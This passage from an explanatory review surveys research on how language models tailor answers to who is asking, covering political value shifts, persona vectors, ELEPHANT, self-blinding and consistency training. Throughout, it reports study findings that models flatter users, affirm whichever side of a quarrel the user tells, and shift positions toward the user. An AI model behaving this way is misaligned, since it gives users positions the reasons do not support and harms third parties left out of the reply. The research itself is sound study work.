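Bhatia and colleagues did not vary the user, so their results concern the default stance and not how far a user could move it. The two are separate quantities. Suppose that training changes every log-odds z on a question into

gz + b.

The constant b moves the default without changing the gap between the answers to two users. The multiplier g makes the default firmer and the gap wider. SFT on mostly neutral replies could therefore give a model a moderate default without making it less responsive to its users.

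The table shows the four combinations for the rent cap, with invented scores from −10 (completely against) to +10 (completely in favour):

| | Moderate default | Extreme default |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No cue +1, tenant +1, landlord +1 | No cue +8, tenant +8, landlord +8 |
| Movable | No cue +1, tenant +5, landlord −3 | No cue +8, tenant +10, landlord +2 |

A political bias audit that never describes the user would give both models with a moderate default the same good result, even though one of them gives the tenant and the landlord opposite answers. A test that only compares answers across users would detect that difference, but it would give both fixed models a perfect score, even though one of them strongly favours the rent cap.

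Advice shows the same distinction between what a model usually does and what it can do. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) classified OLMo 3's replies to people describing personal problems. The share of replies that were reassuring while respecting the person's judgement rose from 26.9% in the base model to 70.2% after SFT and 78.2% after DPO, then fell to 74.0% in the final version.

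Even with six attempts per situation, the final model offered constructive criticism in only 7.9% of the situations that called for it. When the researchers told it what approach a human adviser had taken, the figure rose to 21.7%. Post-training had made reassurance the default without removing the model's ability to criticize constructively.

### Traits that form before post-training

The capacity for sycophancy also appears well before post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the activations of OLMo 3 7B. They had each checkpoint write about a sycophantic character and one with the opposite trait, then averaged the activations for each set of texts. The difference between the two averages is a direction for sycophancy. Steering a model along this direction should make its text more sycophantic, and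 a second model scores the text's sycophancy from 0 to 100.

The method worked after only 0.22% of pretraining. The direction may exist earlier, but before then the model could not write coherently enough for the researchers to find it. Directions from pretraining also worked on the fully post-trained model, though weakly. The earliest raised its sycophancy score by 5 points and the one from the finished base model by 7, compared with 20 for a direction taken from the post-trained model.

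When each checkpoint used its own direction, the increase was 16 points in the base model, 42 after SFT, 26 after DPO and 20 in the final version. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training suppresses traits mainly at the DPO stage, and that the increase rises at SFT probably because a direction is easier to extract from an instruction-tuned model.

The evidence for suppression is fairly weak for sycophancy. The final increase is still larger than in the base model, and the figures varied between 7 and 42 points during pretraining, so a fall from 42 to 26 may be partly noise. Not every trait followed this pattern. Steering toward impoliteness had almost no effect after SFT but worked again after DPO. In Apertus 8B, post-training suppressed the traits less overall.

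These scores measure how much steering along the direction changes the model's behavior, not how sycophantic the model is by default. If DPO had already made the model more sycophantic, steering would have less room to raise the score, so the result is compatible with Blank and colleagues' finding that OLMo 3 agreed with users much more often after DPO.

Sycophancy is also easier to bring out in some finished models than in others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steered two released models toward a wide range of traits. Sycophancy was the fourth most steerable trait in one model but was not among the top five in the other.

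## When adapting to the user helps and when it becomes inconsistency

A developer who can measure how much a model's answers vary with the user still has to decide how much they should vary. Some variation is necessary, because a landlord who asks how a rent cap would affect him needs a different reply from a tenant who asks the same question. Different replies are much harder to justify when both ask whether the city should adopt the cap.

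### The case for uniform answers

The argument that a model should take the same position with everyone has three premises:

1. When people ask a model what it thinks of a policy, its position is useful to them only if it reflects the reasons for and against the policy.
2. The identity of the person asking is not one of those reasons.
3. Each user sees one reply and cannot tell whether someone else would have received the opposite one.

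If the model tells the tenant that the cap is worth having and tells the landlord that it is a mistake, at least one of them gets a position that the reasons don't support, and neither can correct for it. That is unfair to whoever got the worse answer. It also makes the model unpredictable, because an auditor who asks the question learns only what the model tells auditors. Users who keep reading their own side of the argument may also end up in an echo chamber.

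The second premise needs a qualification. Someone who owns four flats may know what repairs cost, and those costs are evidence about the cap. But they should count just as much if the tenant mentions them.

A more serious objection is that a model can be consistent and still give everyone bad answers. A model with a fixed, extreme default treats the tenant and the landlord alike, but pushes both toward the same extreme position. The worry about echo chambers also has less support than the other two. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) traces it to research on recommender systems and notes that there is still little evidence on how personalized language models affect people.

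### The case for adaptation

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. A reply helps only if it meets the need that the user actually has.
2. People weigh values differently, and in decisions about their own lives their own weighting should count.
3. People understand an explanation better when it starts from what they already know and care about.

A model that ignores who is asking will therefore often serve people worse than one that pays attention.

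Each premise supports less adaptation than it seems to. Under the first, the model usually has to guess the user's need, and its guesses about groups can be badly exaggerated, since post-training tends to make models respond more strongly to an assigned group without matching real people better. The second applies to a user's choice of career or diet, but a rent cap binds tenant and landlord alike, so neither person's values can settle the question for both. The third only justifies explaining the same conclusion differently.

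The two arguments therefore conflict less than they appear to. The first is about the conclusion a model gives when two people ask the same question. The second is about needs, personal choices and explanations, which can differ while that conclusion stays the same.

*A roadmap to pluralistic alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) similarly distinguishes three ways a model can respect different values. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers. A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective when asked to. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population would.

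Both the tenant and the landlord could receive the same Overton-style reply, which would respect their values without guessing them. A steerable model could tailor its reply, but only to a perspective the user chooses. A distributional model might support the cap in 60% of its replies and oppose it in the rest. The tenant and the landlord could then get opposite answers by chance. This would not be a value shift, because the answers would not depend on who they are.

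Kirk and colleagues (2024) weigh the benefits of aligning models with individual users, such as usefulness and wider access, against risks such as profiling and the reinforcement of users' biases. They leave open what limits should apply and who should set them.

### Four tests

Four questions can help to separate useful adaptation from inconsistency:

- Does the cue bear on what the user needs?
- Does the conclusion change, or only the explanation?
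- Did the user ask for tailoring?
- Would the replies survive if both users read both of them?

A difference between the two answers survives the exchange if the model could openly give a reason for it that would make sense to both users. One of them may still be displeased, since a landlord may dislike any honest answer in favour of the cap.

| Case | Cue bears on need | Conclusion changes | User asked | Survives exchange | Result |
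|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whether the city should cap rents, the model tells the tenant yes and the landlord no | No | Yes | No | No | Inconsistency |
| Both ask how the cap would affect them, and get different forecasts | Yes | Yes | Yes, in effect | Yes | Useful |
| A student and an economist get the same conclusion in different detail | Yes | No | No | Yes | Useful |
| A landlord asks for the best case against the cap, for a speech | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Useful |
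| An elderly engineer gets a simplified answer to a technical question | No | No | No | No | Over-accommodation |
| A vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas gets the same beef recipes as everyone else | Yes | No | No | Yes | Under-accommodation |

No single test is enough. The engineer's answer reaches the right conclusion, so only the other tests reveal its problem. The vegetarian's recipes pass the exchange test because identical replies always pass it, so a developer who checks only for consistency will never notice under-accommodation. The exchange test is most useful when two users get the same conclusion but opposite rankings of values, such as a secure home and property rights, because the model could not defend both rankings to someone who had read both replies.

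The question about tailoring is the hardest to apply. Even users who describe themselves in ChatGPT's custom instructions may be asking only for relevant examples, and wanting help that fits their situation does not mean they want to be told their politics are correct.

### When both sides of a quarrel ask

Personal conflicts suit the exchange test because two people really do ask about the same events. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for social sycophancy, which the paper defines as excessive protection of a user's self-image. For 1,591 Reddit forum posts where readers had judged the poster not at fault, GPT-4o rewrote the story from the other person's point of view. The models then judged each narrator with a single label.

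On average, the models told both narrators they were not at fault in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models affirm whichever side the user presents, whereas people would pick one side.

The 48% is weaker evidence of adaptation than it looks. Reddit readers judged only the original posts, so it is unknown how many of them would also have cleared a sympathetic narrator telling the other side. A model that is lenient toward everyone would also clear both people. In a further experiment, the researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the narrator was no longer the user. The share of pairs in which the model cleared both people hardly changed, falling from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama 3 8B, and rising from 67% to 68% for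 Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from hearing one side of the story, or from leniency, rather than from the user's involvement.

The rewriting had a much larger effect on how the models spoke to people. In free-text replies, the share of pairs in which GPT-4o offered emotional validation to both sides fell from 69% to 29%. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 57% to 4%. Validation seems to depend more than the verdict does on whether the model is addressing the person concerned.

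Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, ran a cleaner test. They wrote 60 disputes over matters such as shared flats, loans and inheritance, and put both sides' accounts in every prompt. They varied only the order of the accounts and which one was labelled "my side". The model had to answer "You" or "Them".

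Qwen2.5 7B's log-odds of favouring a position were 16.1 higher when the user held it than when the other person did, and the model leaned toward the user in all 60 disputes. For GPT-4.1 the average difference was 9.3, which multiplies the odds by more than 10,000, although it leaned against the user in a minority of disputes. The models had both sides of each dispute, so one-sided information cannot explain the shift. This is a value shift in the strict sense, and it fails all four tests.

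### What agreement does to people

Inconsistency might be justified if users were better off with replies that take their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) reports experiments on this question. After advice from a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to take steps to repair it. They also rated the advice higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

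In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This suggests that a reply can fail the exchange test just by leaving someone out.

These results matter for anyone who wants users to decide how much adaptation is good, because people gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less likely to mend a relationship. The harm fell partly on the other person in the relationship, who never gave a rating. The same ratings can feed back into training. For *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues took advice conversations from three preference datasets and found that 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones.

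### What personalization does to people

The evidence that personalization harms people is much weaker than the evidence that agreement does. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received no information about them, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third's received a profile based on a long survey.

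Participants rated both personalized models as much more tailored to them. But personalization did not change how close people felt to the model, how useful or competent they thought it was, or how many of its impossible suggestions they accepted. Closeness and perceived usefulness rose over the five days in all three groups, so repeated use mattered more than tailoring.

There were some differences, and they depended on the kind of personalization:

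- People whose model remembered earlier conversations disclosed more personal details as the days went by, though they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate.
- People in that group also accepted slightly more of the model's plausible suggestions in a final task.
- Comfort with asking other people for advice fell in the control and memory groups, but not in the survey group.

The first two results come from exploratory analyses without a correction for multiple comparisons, so they may not hold up.

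After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined than the control group to take the model's advice. In the memory group, the instructions to personalize must explain this, because the model had no earlier conversations to draw on that day and differed from the control only in having those instructions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a model knows things about them too early, but that can't explain the result in the memory group, where the model had no such knowledge yet.

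The study provides evidence only about advice that draws on a person's circumstances, which is the kind of adaptation most likely to pass the tests. The models used facts that people had supplied and were told not to speculate beyond them, and nobody measured whether the models' positions changed.

### Memory and the pull toward agreement

Personalization can still make a model more likely to agree with the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 American students to use a chatbot for two weeks and collected an average of 90 queries from each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal stories based on Reddit posts in which readers had judged the author to be in the wrong. They compared how often the models failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong when given no background, a student's conversations,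 or a memory profile distilled from those conversations.

| Model | No background | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

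A profile contains less information than the conversations it is based on, so information alone cannot explain why the profile had the larger effect in three of the models. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may matter more than the content. The first-day result of the five-day study is consistent with this. A model may treat "personalize your reply" partly as a request to be agreeable, which is not what the user asked for.

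Unrelated conversations of the same length, which described no particular person, also raised agreement, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini. Some of what looks like adaptation to a person may therefore be a side effect of a long prompt. The Llama figures are the least reliable because the researchers had to discard many of its contexts after the model produced gibberish.

The students also rated, from 1 to 4, how closely short explanations of possible government policies matched their own politics. Adding the students' conversations made no significant difference on average. But the rating rose by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini with each step up in how accurately the student thought the model had described their politics. This fits the two-step account, in which a model must guess a user's view before it can move toward it.

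But the evidence for that is only suggestive. The same students rated both the description and the explanations, and the regression has no separate term for how favourably a student rates things in general. Generous raters could produce the same pattern even if the model did not adapt.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's published rules leave a lot of room for tailoring on request. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which the company's rules come first, then the developer's instructions and then the user's. Most guidelines are defaults that developers and users can override within the limits of the company's rules. The default on contested matters is to help people make their own decisions without steering them toward an agenda. Under the four tests, a request for tailoring can justify a different reply, but the landlord who merely mentions his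 flats should get the ordinary one.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also commits the company never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. This rules out a hidden instruction to favour landlords, but it doesn't cover a shift that a model picks up by accident in training, which is the kind most of the evidence concerns.

Anthropic tries to reinforce its standard of even-handedness with a system prompt. *claude.ai* adds a public set of instructions on even-handedness to every conversation, while the interface for developers does not. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7 with and without those instructions on pairs of politically opposed prompts:

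| Version | Equal helpfulness | Equal sentiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | 39.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with the instructions | 52.4% | 50.8% | 51.6% |
| A model trained for political consistency | 95.1% | 61.5% | 78.3% |

The instructions made the tone of the replies more equal, but many fully helpful replies became only partly helpful, so the average did not improve. This is a small example of how making replies more consistent can make them less useful. Like Anthropic's standard, the test compares replies to opposite requests, not replies to the same question from different users.

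### Hiding the user works better than an instruction to ignore the user

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to favour the person asking. Christian and Mazor tried this on their 60 disputes. Qwen2.5 strongly favoured the user whatever the instruction. GPT-4.1 became less biased when the prompt told it to ignore which party was the user, but when told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other party by 5.9 log-odds. Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem in *ELEPHANT*. Models told to validate people less "when it is appropriate to do so" tended to change nearly all their replies or hardly any.

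Asking a model how it would decide without certain information can move its answer further from the one it gives without that information than simply leaving the information in the prompt. In a separate experiment, Christian and Mazor gave the models 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Including race and gender moved GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.9 log-odds. When the prompt included them but asked how the model would have decided without knowing them, its answers were 9.2 log-odds away from the ones it gave when it didn't know them.

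Their remedy, self-blinding, has the model check how it would judge a dispute without knowing which side is the user's, rather than imagine it. A second copy of the model receives the dispute with "my side" and "their side" replaced by arbitrary letters, and the first copy reads the second copy's verdict before answering. GPT-4.1 followed the blinded verdict 79% of the time, and its bias toward the user became much smaller. Some bias remained because the model accepted verdicts in the user's favour more often than verdicts against the user (83% compared with 76%).

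Christian and Mazor interpret this as knowing sycophancy, since the model had an unbiased answer in front of it. A simpler possible explanation is that the first copy's prompt still contains the words "my side", which bias it toward the user and make it more likely to accept a verdict that favors the user. Using the blinded verdict directly would avoid the problem. The method also depends on someone removing the right details. On their own, the models rarely queried a blinded copy about a dispute, and when they did, they often left out information it needed.

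Turning a user's claims into questions works on the same principle. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) paired 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, with ten matching statements each. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to them, and two models graded the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to statements scored higher, especially when the user claimed to be "convinced".

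The researchers then compared ways of handling the statements. These are their estimates on a log-odds scale, where higher means more sycophantic:

| Treatment of the statement | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Answered as written | 1.13 |
| Answered with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model rewrites it as a question, then answers | 0.16 |
| One model rewrites it, and another sees only the question | −0.55 |

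The most effective version hides the user's claim from the answering model, so this remedy is also a kind of blinding. It is less certain how much this steadies the model's position. A bare question contains no view to agree with, so graders have less to mark as agreement, whatever the model concludes. A direct test would check whether the model reaches the same conclusion after "I believe that X" and "I believe that not X". Dubois and colleagues included both versions of every statement but averaged the scores.

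Both methods discard information that a good adviser might want. Rewriting "I am convinced that I should stop taking my medication" as a question removes the sign that the person may be about to act. Dubois and colleagues warn of lost empathy and altered intent in such areas. Blinding a model to the landlord's flats is harmless when he asks about the city's policy, but would make it impossible to forecast his income. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that fairness sometimes requires awareness of a fact rather than blindness to it.

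### Training for the same answer

Consistency training tries to build the same result into the model. In the version called bias-augmented consistency training, the developer first asks the question without a cue and records the model's reply y. The developer then adds a cue, such as "I own four flats", and trains the model to give the same reply by minimizing

−log π(y | question with cue).

Activation consistency training works on the model's internal state. It minimizes the average of

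‖h(question with cue) − h₀(question)‖²,

where h is the activations of the model in training and h₀ those of the original model, over the part of the text that both prompts share. Neither method needs to know the right answer, so both can be used on contested questions, unlike a penalty for endorsing false beliefs.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Both methods made the models less likely to adopt a wrong answer that the user preferred, without lowering their accuracy on ordinary exam questions. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers copied the activations from the plain question into Gemma 2 2B while it read the version with the cue. The model then resisted the cue 86% of the time, up from 49%.

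Consistency training does harm when it teaches a model to ignore cues that deserve attention. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four consistency training methods and tested them with both right and wrong suggestions. Training reduced the influence of right suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones, and in most cases slightly more (1.1 to 1.4 times as much). This follows from the training objective, which a model can satisfy completely by ignoring the cue.

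The effect also depended on the cue's position. The researchers had placed every training cue before the question, and when they moved the cue to the end of the prompt, the two methods that work on a model's internal state removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence. A model trained on users who introduce themselves first might therefore still be influenced when a landlord mentions his flats at the end of the prompt.

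Consistency training creates a further problem on contested questions because it makes the model's reply without a cue the standard for everyone. If the model's default leans left, the training teaches it to give the landlord the same left-leaning answer, and the objection about uniformly bad answers fully applies. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that consistency training can worsen a model's existing faults.

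Training on two kinds of example could protect useful adaptation. When the landlord asks whether the city should cap rents, the target would be the answer the model would give without the cue. When he asks how a cap would affect his income, the target would be an answer that uses the cue. Calibrated accommodation pairs apply a similar idea to style.

The first attempt at selective training had discouraging results. Gupta and colleagues made the target depend on whether the suggestion was right, but this mostly weakened the effect of suggestions overall. A model that doesn't know the answer to an exam question can't tell a right suggestion from a wrong one. A model has a better chance of learning to distinguish "should the city do this?" from "what will this do to me?", because that difference is visible in the prompt, though it would still struggle with the many users who ask both at once.
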